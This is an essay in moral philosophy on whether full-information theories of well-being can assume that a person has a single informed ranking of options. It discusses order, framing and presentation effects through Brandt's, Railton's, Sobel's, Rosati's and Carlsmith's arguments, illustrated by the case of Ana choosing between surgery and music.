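# Indeterminacy and order effects in what a person would want if fully informed

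## Informed desires and the assumption that there is one set of them

A theory of well-being explains what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. On one leading theory, the desire-fulfillment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Many philosophers amend this theory so that what counts is what the person would want if fully informed. The amended versions are called full-information theories.

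The same facts might leave a person with different final desires depending on the order in which she learns them, how they are worded, or whether she reads about something or experiences it herself. If so, there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed, and a theory that defines her good by that answer would leave her good partly undefined.

In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) traces the idea to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered equating a person's good with what that person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Richard Brandt in 1979 and Peter Railton in 1986 gave it the two formulations set out below.

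### Why actual desires fall short

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveler called Lonnie who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would unsettle his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Clear fluids would quickly help, and would even ease his homesickness. His desire for milk rests on a mistake about what is wrong with him. If he knew the facts, he would want to want the clear fluids.

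Ignorance can also keep a person from wanting something good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. On Sobel's account, information should matter because a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person wrongly imagines it. If the desire remains after the person corrects the picture, it is a desire for the option as it really is.

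Heathwood points out that a defender of actual desires can explain cases like Lonnie's without the amendment. The defender can say that getting the craved thing is good in itself, and that the harm lies in the many other desires it frustrates later, such as the desire not to feel sick. But the standard response is idealization, the move from actual to better-informed desires.

### Brandt's formula and Railton's

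Brandt called his test for rational desires "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading because the process needs no therapist. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information by repeatedly representing it in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt ruled out anything that might bring someone else's values into the process: the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive the process or be produced by it, and irrational if it could not survive it. Brandt proposed that philosophers replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire in this sense.

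Brandt's standard is demanding. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, his ideally rational agent is vividly aware of every relevant item at once, and the facts have influenced that agent's desires as much as they can. Brandt applied no further test to desires that survive this process. He accepted that some desires, learned early and firmly, might resist any amount of reflection, and he counted them as rational. Sennett objects that this makes a compulsive eater's craving rational if it persists when the eater is fully aware of the dangers.

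Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no errors in reasoning about means and ends, and has complete and vivid knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would pick out in this way.

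The second step is there because A+ and A have different needs. For instance, A may badly need information that A+ already has. In another example, which Heathwood borrows from the philosopher James Griffin, a fully informed Griffin might love caviar, but the actual Griffin, with his untrained palate, wouldn't benefit from a gift of it. A+ can take that into account and advise against the caviar.

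### Where uniqueness comes in

Brandt and Railton both write as if the process had one outcome. Brandt classified every desire as either rational or irrational, and Sennett complains that Brandt gave no argument for this. A desire that survived one careful course of cognitive psychotherapy but disappeared in another, equally careful one would have no clear place in that scheme. Railton says that the views of A+ generate a ranking of A's possible interests from better to worse. If two versions of A+ generated different rankings, the definition would not settle which ranking determined A's good.

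On Railton's account, facts about A's constitution and circumstances make something good for A, and the wants of A+ merely reflect those facts. This may not avoid the indeterminacy, because he identifies the relevant facts as the ones A+ would draw on in forming his view. If two equally well-informed versions of Lonnie drew on exactly the same facts about him and still wanted different things for him, the facts would favor neither version's wants.

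Railton raises the problem in a footnote, where he asks whether the description of A+, or the psychology of desire, is definite enough for his purposes. Part of his tentative answer is that people often do know how a small change of belief would change a desire. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him. A large change of belief can be a series of small ones, so one might extrapolate step by step to A+. This works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

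Full-information theorists cannot explain conflicting results by saying that the process is only a guide to the person's good, because on their theories the informed desires make the thing good. Sobel discusses a comparison by David Enoch, a critic of idealization. If two well-made watches show different times, at least one is wrong, because the time does not depend on watches. But if a watch's reading made it noon, no reading could be wrong. Two sound procedures with different results would be like two watches of this second kind, with no independent time to check them against. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's procedure must therefore give a determinate answer in principle, or the analysis fails. Railton's theory offers no direct description of a person's good, only a procedure whose outcome determines it. Carlsmith, in *On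 the limits of idealized values*, lists indeterminacy among the problems for the broader view that an idealized version of a person determines what that person should value.

### Notation

Some notation makes the assumption precise. Let *O* be the set of options open to a person. An idealization procedure is a specified way of taking the person from actual knowledge to full information, and it is admissible if the theory in question accepts it as a proper way of becoming informed. Let *P* be the set of admissible procedures. Each procedure *p* in *P* ends in an informed self, the person as he or she would be when *p* is complete. That informed self has an informed ranking of the options, *R*ₚ. (On Railton's version, *R*ₚ is the order in which the informed self would want the actual self to pursue them.) Uniqueness is then the condition that

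*R*ₚ = *R*_q for every *p* and *q* in *P*.

If the condition holds, the subscripts are unnecessary, because there is only one ranking *R*. One option is then better for the person than another if and only if *R* places it higher. Convergence is the claim that the condition holds, that is, that all admissible procedures end in the same informed ranking.

Uniqueness fails if two procedures disagree about even one pair of options. It requires the informed selves to rank the options in *O* the same way, but not to be alike in memory or temperament. Whether it holds also depends on how many procedures a theory admits into *P*. A theory that admits only one satisfies the condition trivially, but it then needs a reason for admitting only that one. Neither Brandt's formula nor Railton's is so restrictive on its face. Brandt's terms "repeatedly", "vividly" and "at an appropriate time" allow many different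 sequences, and Railton's description of A+ covers what A+ knows and how well he reasons, but not how he came to know it.

### Ana's choice

Ana is nineteen and must choose whether to become a surgeon, a musician or a clerk in a town office. She knows little about any of these lives. Suppose there are thirty things to learn, ten about each life, covering the hours, the pay, the chance of failure, the company she would keep, what an ordinary day is like, and how well her dexterity and temperament would suit the work. If she learns everything about one life before starting the next, she can take the three lives in six orders. If she can mix the items freely, there are 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², possible orders.

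Suppose Ana could take either of two such routes. On the first, she starts with surgery and comes to care about being needed, and by the time she reaches music, it strikes her as a pleasant thing to do on Sundays. Her informed ranking is surgeon, musician, clerk. On the second, she starts with music and learns to hear things in a quartet that she hadn't known were there. When she gets to surgery, she admires it but doesn't want it as her career. Her informed ranking is musician, surgeon, clerk. She learns the same thirty things on both routes. The example only illustrates what a failure of uniqueness would be, and does not show that real people work like this.

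Lonnie's goal of feeling better stays the same as he learns, and each fact bears on how to achieve it. Facts about the means to a fixed end support the same conclusion in any order, so his case, though it best motivates full-information theories, cannot test their assumption of uniqueness. Ana's learning, however, may change her ends. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes a case closer to hers. David, miserable abroad like Lonnie, does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang notes that David's present desires may not reveal whether his informed self would favor it, since some people who have never listened to music would become devoted to it once they did. If early lessons can create such a desire in Ana, she may judge later lessons by it.

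Railton's second step does not help Ana either. Shemmer argues that an informed self has to start from its own desires and adjust them to the actual person's circumstances, and that Railton supplies no standard for the adjustment. An Ana who has come to love surgery would start from different desires than an Ana who has come to love music.

### Order, framing and manner of presentation

There are three ways in which admissible procedures could deliver the same facts and produce different rankings.

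One is order. An order effect is a difference in outcome caused only by the sequence in which a person meets the same items, with the wording and the medium held fixed. Sobel mentions order when describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the palate between flavors and varies the sequence, so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil whichever comes first. Treating order as a nuisance to control for is reasonable if the taster has a steady underlying liking, but the dispute is over whether Ana has one. Lives are also less like ice cream than they seem, because, as Norlin (1995) remarks in a review of the philosopher Connie Rosati, choosing a flavor does not give the chooser new tastes.

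Framing is another. A framing effect is a difference in choice caused by how the same options are described or how the person is asked about them. Ana might read that nine in ten surgical trainees qualify, or that one in ten does not. She might be asked which life she would choose, or which she would give up first. A fully informed Ana would know that the two sentences about trainees are equivalent, but it does not follow that she would respond to them alike, because that also depends on her psychology. Giving her both descriptions does not solve the problem, since she would still read one of them first and the order could affect her choice.

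Procedures can also differ in how they present the information, including the medium, the vividness, and whether Ana learns from experience or from a report. She could read about a night shift, watch a film of one, or work one. Full-information theorists have tried to specify how the information should be presented. Brandt asked for ideal vividness and Sidgwick for an emotional forecast, while Sobel counts an accurate impression of what an option would be like among the facts themselves. If Sobel is right, an Ana who has only read about night shifts is not yet fully informed, and her procedure does not belong in *P*. This narrows *P* but leaves more than one member, because someone still has to decide how vividly to present a death on the operating table compared with a bad review of a recital. Shemmer considers a stronger requirement, that the informed person have experienced all the lives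 available. Order would then matter again, because Ana cannot live them all at once. Several critics, including Sobel himself, have doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life open to them.

### Indeterminacy, ignorance and ties

Ana might say "I don't know whether surgery or music would be better for me" in three quite different situations.

She may not know the answer because, although all the procedures in *P* agree, nobody can carry them out to learn what they agree on. Sobel reports a common complaint that nobody could find out much about what such an idealized person would want. The complaint may well be fair, but it concerns knowledge, and a single ranking would satisfy uniqueness even if it were hidden. Railton raises a related worry that informing a person may disturb the interests one is trying to measure. He treats this as the kind of interference that also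 affects surveys of ordinary preferences, and he does not think it justifies skepticism. His talk of measurement makes sense if there is an interest to disturb.

Indeterminacy is the absence of any fact that settles the question. If Ana's two routes are both admissible and end as described, someone who knew every informed ranking still couldn't say which life is better for her, because there would be nothing more to find out. Other comparisons may still be determinate. The clerk's job comes last on both routes, and a theorist could keep the verdicts that hold on every admissible ranking, a method called supervaluation.

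A tie is a different case, in which every informed Ana ranks surgery and music equally. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and says that this would make a person's good "pluralistic" without making it problematic. Shemmer likewise sees no reason for a theory to choose between several equally good states. If a surgeon's pay rose slightly, but enough for Ana to care about, a tie would break in favor of surgery. If her informed selves disagreed instead, the one who prefers music by a wide margin would still prefer it after the raise. Ana could also settle a tie by tossing a coin, and none of her informed selves would mind the result. When they disagree, one of them will think she has taken the worse life, whichever way the coin falls.

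## The argument that one person has many fully informed selves

Ana's two routes are fictional, but between 1988 and 1995 four critics of Brandt and Railton argued that real people would face the same difficulty or a worse one.

Their arguments would establish different conclusions. If two admissible procedures end in different rankings, a person has many informed selves, and her good is undefined wherever those selves disagree. She has no informed self if nobody could ever complete an admissible procedure, and a full-information theory then gives no verdict about her good. Either result would be a more serious problem for the theory than our not knowing a single ranking that does exist.

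### Many ways of knowing everything

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, observes that the same facts can be presented in many forms, which may move a person differently. Ana could read either a table of figures or a bereaved father's letter to learn how often surgeons lose patients. Even if both were accurate, the letter might put her off surgery when the table would not. Brandt's restrictions on how the person is informed remove some of these differences, but not the one between the table and the letter.

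Velleman also points out that nobody can know everything, so Ana's psychology would have to change a great deal before she could, perhaps by gaining a larger memory or a stronger imagination. In a passage that Campbell (2006) quotes in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Velleman writes that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick", and that what she would want may depend on which of them she undergoes. Campbell calls this the problem of counterfactual indeterminacy.

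A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something false were true, and some counterfactuals are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what would follow if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi French, and nothing in the actual history of music favors either possibility. "If Ana knew everything, she would most want to be a surgeon" may be unclear in the same way. On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, it is true only if she most wants surgery in all of the possible situations closest to the actual one in which she knows everything. If she most wants surgery in some of these and music in others, it is false that she would most want surgery and also false that she would most want music. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory counts both statements as indeterminate, and neither theory gives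 her a ranking of the two careers.

The argument runs as follows:

1. To become fully informed, a person would need changes to her psychology and some way of representing the facts to herself.
2. More than one combination of changes and representations would make her fully informed.
3. Some of these combinations would leave her with different rankings of her options.
4. Nothing in the theory favors one combination over the others.
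5. So there is no single ranking that she would have if fully informed.

If the premises are true, Ana has many informed selves. The weak point is the psychological claim that the rankings would differ. In the passage on alterations, the claim is only that they may differ.

A person's fully informed selves surely would not disagree about desires like Lonnie's craving for milk, and a defender of full-information theories can add that many everyday mistakes are like his. This limits how much of a person's good is undefined, but it does not help with Ana's case, where her ends are at stake. The defender could also stipulate one way of becoming informed. Campbell warns that this choice might be arbitrary, or that a theorist might make it to get the results they want.

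### Repetition, and whether the new desires are better

Brandt required the person to represent the facts repeatedly. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), objected that the number of repetitions can itself affect how someone reacts, for instance by leaving them bored, bitter or indifferent. Suppose Ana watches a recording of an operation that goes wrong. The first time, she is horrified. By the fifth viewing she understands what the surgeons were trying to do, and by the fiftieth she feels nothing. She knows the same facts after the fiftieth viewing as after the fifth, and Brandt's formula does not specify when to stop.

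The manner of presentation is so far just another source of multiple informed selves. But Loeb also asked whether desires that depend on it are improvements on the ones the person started with, and that question arises even if all procedures agree. Sobel's reason in 2009 for trusting informed desires was that they correct false pictures, but Ana's indifference after fifty viewings does not correct any false picture of surgery. If the manner of presentation always has some influence, part of every informed ranking has nothing to do with getting the facts right. Theorists could give Ana a single informed self by agreeing on one manner of presentation, but she could still ask why that self's boredom should count.

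Campbell answers the point about repetition by imagining an informed self who has each experience with no memory of having had it before. He considers the objection that people tire of vanilla ice cream if they eat it regularly, even though the flavor stays the same. He replies that these people enjoy the later servings less, whereas his informed self has exactly the same experience again, including the enjoyment. This deals with boredom, but Brandt cannot use it because cognitive psychotherapy relies on repetition having a cumulative effect. If the person forgot each session, a groundless fear would return at full strength every time.

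According to Shemmer, Rosati had a similar worry about improvement, that becoming fully informed would change a person's character so much that nobody could be sure it had not introduced repugnant traits. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes are beneficial. That is plausible for a better memory or the loss of a groundless fear. But calling a change in what a person cares about "beneficial" requires a standard, and the only one a full-information theory supplies is the informed ranking. Informed selves will usually approve of whatever made them as they are. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may think of it as brainwashing, but if he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes.

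### Living every life in turn

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. On his view, to rank entire lives, an informed self has to know what each would be like for the person living it. Descriptions cannot convey all of this, so the informed self apparently has to live the lives. It can either remember the earlier lives while living the later ones or forget them.

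Suppose that the informed self remembers the lives it has already lived. Campbell illustrates the problem with someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock the informed self in the first life, but in every later life it would know the news was coming and would not react as the person really living that life would. Similarly, if Ana lives as a surgeon first, she arrives at the conservatory with forty years of operating behind her, and a bad audition may hardly trouble her. She needed to know what music would be like for a nineteen-year-old who had never operated on anyone, but she finds out what it is like for a retired surgeon. Whatever order she chooses, only the first life gives her an accurate impression.

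The order may well affect Ana's ranking. The more basic problem is that her ranking would rest on distorted impressions of most of the lives, even if all six orders of the three lives led to the same ranking. If this is the only way to find out what the lives are like, Ana has no fully informed self.

Now suppose that the informed self forgets. Campbell compares this to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer remembers clearly afterward. Each life now gives an accurate impression, but Ana judges it as the person she has become in it. She might rank surgery first as a surgeon and music first as a musician. As a clerk, she might have come to value her free evenings and think the other two foolish. Each of the three knows her own life as well as anyone could, and none has a better claim to speak for Ana. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. It also arises within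 a single life. Campbell's example is Susan, who is fifty. A theorist might idealize Susan as she was at five or at twenty, or as she is now. If people judge best at the end of their lives, there is also a different elderly Susan to act as judge for each way the rest of her life could go.

A person therefore has many informed selves if they forget and none if they remember. A theorist could try to combine the many selves' verdicts into one, but would need a rule for weighing them, and different rules could produce different rankings.

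One reply, which Anton Tupa defended in a 2006 dissertation, is that nobody has to live a life to judge it. He argued that propositional knowledge, the kind that people can put into sentences, is enough, and he doubted that knowing what an experience is like is evaluative in any important sense. He must be right in many cases. Ana does not need to live through a ruinous addiction to rank it below the other options. But she might learn from an accurate report that she would come to love surgery if she took it up, and music if she took that up, and this would not settle which love to prefer. Reports also have to be worded and ordered in some way, so a theorist who relies on them avoids Sobel's problem but still has Velleman's.

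### Does the standard have to be flawless?

Campbell accepts that the informed self has to live the lives, but he thinks the critics demand too much accuracy. He proposes ranking lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside, rather than by what the informed self wants. The informed self lives each life without remembering the others, then wakes and compares them in pairs, as many times as it likes. A life gets two points each time it beats another, one for a tie and none for a loss.

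The points handle differences too small to notice. Suppose the informed self cannot tell whether life *X* is more satisfying than *Y*, or *Y* than *Z*, but is sure that *X* is more satisfying than *Z*. Then *X* scores 1 + 2 = 3, *Y* scores 1 + 1 = 2, and *Z* scores 0 + 1 = 1. This gives a clear ranking, even though "too close to tell" is not transitive. Campbell says such a ranking should be accurate, if not perfectly precise, and would be far more reliable than the comparisons people trust in ordinary life.

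He also expects different informed selves to agree. He argues that how satisfying an experience is is part of the experience, and that the informed self only has to report which of two experiences felt better. He suggests that a lab rat might be able to do this by pressing levers. If he is right, both Velleman's problem and Sobel's disappear, because how the informed self acquired its information no longer matters much.

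This works because Campbell assumes there is already a fact about how satisfying each life is. He admits that without such a fact he knows of no adequate solution to the problem of too many voices. Full-information theorists have no such fact about a person's good, and they cannot simply adopt Campbell's ranking, because people do not always want the most satisfying life. Campbell imagines someone whose most satisfying option is to become a serial killer, and he hopes that most people, if idealized, would not want this for themselves. He grants that on Railton's theory, different idealized versions of a person could arrive at very different rankings.

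So a rough standard can be good enough, provided that it measures something. Full-information theorists can draw a more modest conclusion from this reply, that some distortions are too small to affect a comparison between very different options, such as a career in music and a ruinous addiction. Careers in surgery and music may be too close for this to apply.

### Appreciating every life at once

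Even if the informed self could live all the lives and remember them clearly, someone would still have to compare the memories. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati doubts that anyone could. Norlin, in his review, explains her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between them partly means choosing which sensibilities to have. A normal person can fully appreciate one of these lives only by already being a certain sort of person, and nobody can be both sorts. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own, and therefore no basis for preferring one life to the other. Shemmer argues more briefly that comparing the lives means occupying conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible. He thinks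 this argument succeeds against the usual form of the theory.

Rosati concludes that the fully informed adviser is incoherent, and therefore that there are no informed selves. This would be worse for the theory than having too many, since even the verdict on Lonnie's milk is supposed to come from such an adviser. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to "vexing problems", not that the adviser is impossible. That seems fair, but the obvious way to solve the problems is to give the adviser a definite personality, and there are many to choose from. A sympathetic adviser and an obtuse one would each have a basis for preferring one of the lives, and they would probably prefer different ones. The repaired theory would then have many informed selves.

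Campbell's discussion of an obtuse adviser runs into this difficulty. The adviser is fully absorbed in a sympathetic person's life while living it, but he is obtuse again when he wakes and may not do justice to what he remembers. Campbell replies that experiencing so many points of view would gradually make him less obtuse. Perhaps it would, but then a sympathetic person would be making the comparison, and part of the question of which sort of person to be would already be decided.

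Campbell has a better reply to the claim that comparison requires appreciating both lives at once. He concedes that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, and people still compare them from memory. However, someone who remembers eating chocolate ice cream usually still likes chocolate, whereas a philanthropist who remembers the sadist's delight perfectly may be sickened by it. The philanthropist could still say honestly how pleasant it was, which is all Campbell asks, but that would not settle whether to want the sadist's life. Campbell says that the demand for a standpoint seems to apply more to judgments that determine value, as on Railton's theory, than to judgments about satisfaction.

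Norlin also suggests requiring the adviser to know less. Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the person knows everything there is to know about her options. If "full information" meant everything she is capable of knowing, the adviser could keep an ordinary character, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the result. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

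This would give Ana an informed self again, but probably more than one. She could learn a great deal about both surgery and music, but perhaps not everything about both. If she had a year, she could spend it in a hospital or in a conservatory, and either way she might learn as much as she could have in that time. Loeb objected to another way of limiting the information, counting only the science of the person's own day, because what is good for someone would then depend, implausibly, on what scientists happened to know when she was alive.

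### Why listen to an informed self?

In a separate argument, Rosati grants that the informed adviser is possible. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that the adviser's wishes may not. Norlin describes someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser must empathize with them to understand how they feel. But if she has no empathy herself, she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

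Beaulieu answers a related part of the argument. Rosati says full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu proposes counting those ideals among the person's motives. A tactless person who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason of her own to listen to a more empathetic adviser. According to Shemmer, Rosati is unsure how strong the argument is. She allows that an informed standpoint can have authority if it speaks to the concerns that made the person seek it.

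The argument matters here because authority might have been a way to choose among a person's informed selves. If only one informed self had a claim on Ana's attention, it would not matter if the others disagreed. But the informed Ana who prefers surgery and the informed Ana who prefers music both have preferences that bear on the concern that made her ask, which was how to spend her life well. The argument does not show that anyone has many informed selves, or that anyone has none.

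### The same books in reverse order

Carlsmith's 2021 essay states path dependence most directly. Even if a person will eventually learn every fact, read every book and have every experience that the procedure requires, he says, it seems possible that one order would lead to "a very different evaluative endpoint" from the reverse order. Real lives often go this way. In his example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to begin a medical residency. This person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians, but might have ended up with different values if they had met someone else first.

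The argument depends on three premises. First, what a person learns early can change what she cares about. Second, what she cares about affects how she responds to what she learns later. Third, learning the rest does not always remove the differences caused by what she learned first. If all three are true, two of her fully informed selves can know the same things but want different things.

This argument requires fewer assumptions than the others. Even if a theorist settled the wording of every fact and the number of repetitions, let Ana rely on reports instead of living the lives, and kept the reports within her abilities, Ana would still have to read them in some order. Carlsmith also considers skipping the process and going straight to a version of the person who already knows everything. He thinks this might not help, because several equally qualified versions could value different things.

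He argues for this from David Hume's view that people cannot work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Ana cannot work out from what she knows now whether to care more about being needed or about making music, she will not be able to work it out from complete knowledge either. But this shows only that the facts leave room for different ends. Ana's temperament might still lead her to the same end whichever way she became fully informed.

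The story about Suzy is weak evidence on this point, because her boyfriend was never fully informed. He read Seneca, but perhaps not Seneca's critics. Some of the influence of a chance meeting might wear off once he had read everything. Whether it does depends on how desires respond to information and on whether well-informed people show order effects. Theorists can state formal conditions for the first, and experiments can test the second. As it stands, the argument shows that full information does not guarantee a single informed self, but not that any actual person has more than one.

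Shemmer gives the example of a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. If another fully informed self learned the same things in a different order and did not convert, neither self would have made a mistake.

Shemmer responds by limiting what an informed self may want for the actual person. The convert may want him to have only desires he could reasonably adopt, given a justification that he or someone he trusts could understand. In practice, the justification must start from goals he already has or should have. If his goals are fixed in this way, the restriction would remove much of the disagreement, since the order of learning would matter no more than it does for Lonnie.

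The restriction also rules out some advice that seems sound. Shemmer imagines a person who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and whose informed self has discovered that vanilla is better. Since none of the person's goals is connected with vanilla, the informed self has no justification for wanting him to want it. Shemmer concludes that the restricted theory falls short of the ordinary idea of what is good for someone. The restricted theory would also not support Sobel's verdict on the pineapple.

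## Choosing one way of becoming informed as the standard

Shemmer restores uniqueness by limiting what an informed self may want for the actual person, but a full-information theory could instead limit how the person becomes informed. If it accepts exactly one idealization procedure, each person has one informed ranking, and at most one of Ana's two routes counts.

A theorist could easily specify a definite procedure, such as having people learn about their options in alphabetical order, but needs a reason to prefer it to others. In English, Ana would study music before surgery. In French, she would study surgery first, because *chirurgienne* (surgeon) comes before *musicienne* (musician). If her ranking depends on which she studies first, what is good for her would depend on the language of the list.

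### Five candidates

Brandt drew his requirements of vividness, repetition and good timing from clinical practice. Sennett explains that many kinds of psychotherapy confront patients with facts and reasoning about their desires. Brandt inferred that when patients then behave differently, their desires have changed. He required repetition because he thought people learn many desires by conditioning. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes his view that a person who keeps having a neutral experience along with a pleasant one comes to respond to both in the same way. One reminder of the facts probably won't undo this conditioning. Timing might matter because a smoker who pictures a diseased lung while reaching for a cigarette is more likely to be put off than one who pictures it a week later.

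These are reasons for Ana to have several vivid, well-timed sessions, but they don't settle Loeb's question about when to stop or which facts she should start with. The number of sessions could also change how much the order matters. Sennett suggests adding a third class to Brandt's two classes of desires, made up of nonrational desires that the process would leave alone, but this doesn't help with a desire that one careful course of sessions would strengthen and another would weaken.

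Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defines a value as something that people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Sobel notes that this requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth, so Ana could ignore the hospital's accounts if they made no difference to what working there would be like. Lewis's standard also fits ordinary practice, since people who doubt whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more afterward.

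The standard specifies what kind of knowledge Ana needs, but not how she should get it. Imagining one life may interfere with imagining another, much as living one life first distorts her experience of the next. If Ana can't imagine both careers perfectly, there may be two equally full states of acquaintance, one in which surgery is clearer to her and one in which music is.

Giving Ana all the facts at once would remove the order of learning. Carlsmith offers a reason for making full information the standard. A fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world, so they have no reason to wait for new information before deciding. He has a minor doubt about imposing this standard on someone who cares little for the truth and would choose self-deception.

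Velleman pointed out that no human mind could take everything in. Brandt admitted this, and advised people to bring the possible outcomes and their probabilities to mind as vividly and equally as they can. Piper objects that Brandt gives no further test of whether they have succeeded. If the risk of failing her exams never affects Ana's decision, Brandt's account allows her to conclude that the risk was irrelevant.

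A theorist could instead imagine a larger mind. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors, and it can't explain the appeal to the actual Carlsmith, who would feel safer creating a world of happy puppies. As with Velleman's alterations, different ways of building such a mind might produce different desires, so the theorist would have to choose a design rather than an order.

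One way to choose a design is to pick the one that changes the person least. Smith (2009) formulates his own theory in roughly this way, holding that to judge something desirable is to believe one would want it in the "nearby possible worlds" in which one is fully rational. The attraction for a full-information theorist is that Ana's informed self would still be recognizably her.

But the theorist has to say what counts as a small change. If it means a small change in what Ana wants, and she already leans slightly toward surgery, the standard favors whichever route preserves that leaning, even if she got it from a television drama. Full-information theorists turned to informed desires to correct desires like that. If it instead means a small change in her memory and intelligence, her two routes may require exactly the same change, and then the standard gives no way to choose between them.

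Becoming fully informed would also change anyone enormously. Carlsmith asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult the nearest possible version of the dog with a godlike mind. He admits this isn't a precise objection, but it weakens the idea that the nearest informed self must speak for the original.

Finally, a theorist could let Ana pick the order herself. She would then have a reason to accept the result that she wouldn't have if the theorist had picked. However, this settles the order only if there is one she would pick. She also has to pick before she knows much about either career, so she might start with surgery just because the hospital is closer to her house.

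### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that full-information theorists can't justify moving from actual to informed desires, let alone one particular way of doing so. He illustrates this with a watch. People charge its battery because a charged watch is more likely to show the right time, but they would have no such reason if the right time were whatever the watch showed.

Full-information theorists likewise can't justify informing people by saying that it makes their desires a more reliable guide to what is good for them. If they do, they admit that some things are good for people independently of what informed people want, and so abandon their theory.

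Sobel describes the other justifications that Enoch considers. One is that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual desires. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could give the same verdicts, so a theorist needs another reason to prefer this one. Another justification is Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice. Enoch thinks people who try to imagine an option more fully take themselves to be finding out whether it is good, which suggests they believe, perhaps falsely, in a good that doesn't depend on their desires.

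Enoch makes one exception, for theorists who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desires as a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. He accepts that they are in a better position to justify idealizing. Sobel replies that this is a large concession, since Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in this spirit.

Carlsmith's example of a robot that wants only to make paperclips supports Enoch's point about independent truths. If its programmers wrote this goal in a particular place in its memory, they could expand the robot's knowledge and then clearly test whether the procedure had gone wrong by checking that the goal was still there. But they wouldn't need the procedure to find out what the robot wanted, because they could read the goal. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place in their heads.

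### What accuracy can justify

Sobel's main reply is that an idealization procedure has independent facts to get right, and that these are facts about what the options would be like, not about what is good for anyone. Experts can run his ice cream test without anyone knowing which flavor is which, and they can see why the taster needs a clean palate without knowing which flavor the taster ought to prefer.

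Enoch also argues that theories like Railton's should start from actual desires, because the appeal of such theories is that a person's good must suit the person as they are. Sobel answers that people rarely feel alienated from desires they would have if they knew more. He says it would be strange to avoid asking locals about restaurants because the resulting desires might seem alien.

Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In the abstract of a talk, Dorsey argues that both sides have missed that idealization can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. He thinks such theories do require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most of their defenders suppose.

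Sobel seems to have given a good reason to inform people, but it is less clear that he has given a reason to inform them in one particular way. He quotes an objection by Arthur Ripstein, who argues that there are so many possible idealizations that nobody could choose among them without looking at their results, and that judging the results would take an independent standard. The ice cream test shows that Ripstein overstates this, because the tester can reject a dirty palate without looking at the results. But suppose the tester has removed every source of error and the taster still prefers whichever flavor comes first. Every taste was accurate, so accuracy gives the tester no reason to prefer one session to the other. Similarly, if both of Ana's routes gave her an accurate impression of all three lives, Sobel's reason for informing her would count in favor of both.

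Sobel mentions a different defense, that a person who forms desires in light of complete and accurate information is more rational. He sets it aside, partly because Lewis didn't require complete information. Hallvard Lillehammer objects that this defense relies on a notion of rationality that is already evaluative. Even if he is wrong, the defense would help choose between Ana's routes only if one order of study, surgery first or music first, were more rational than the other.

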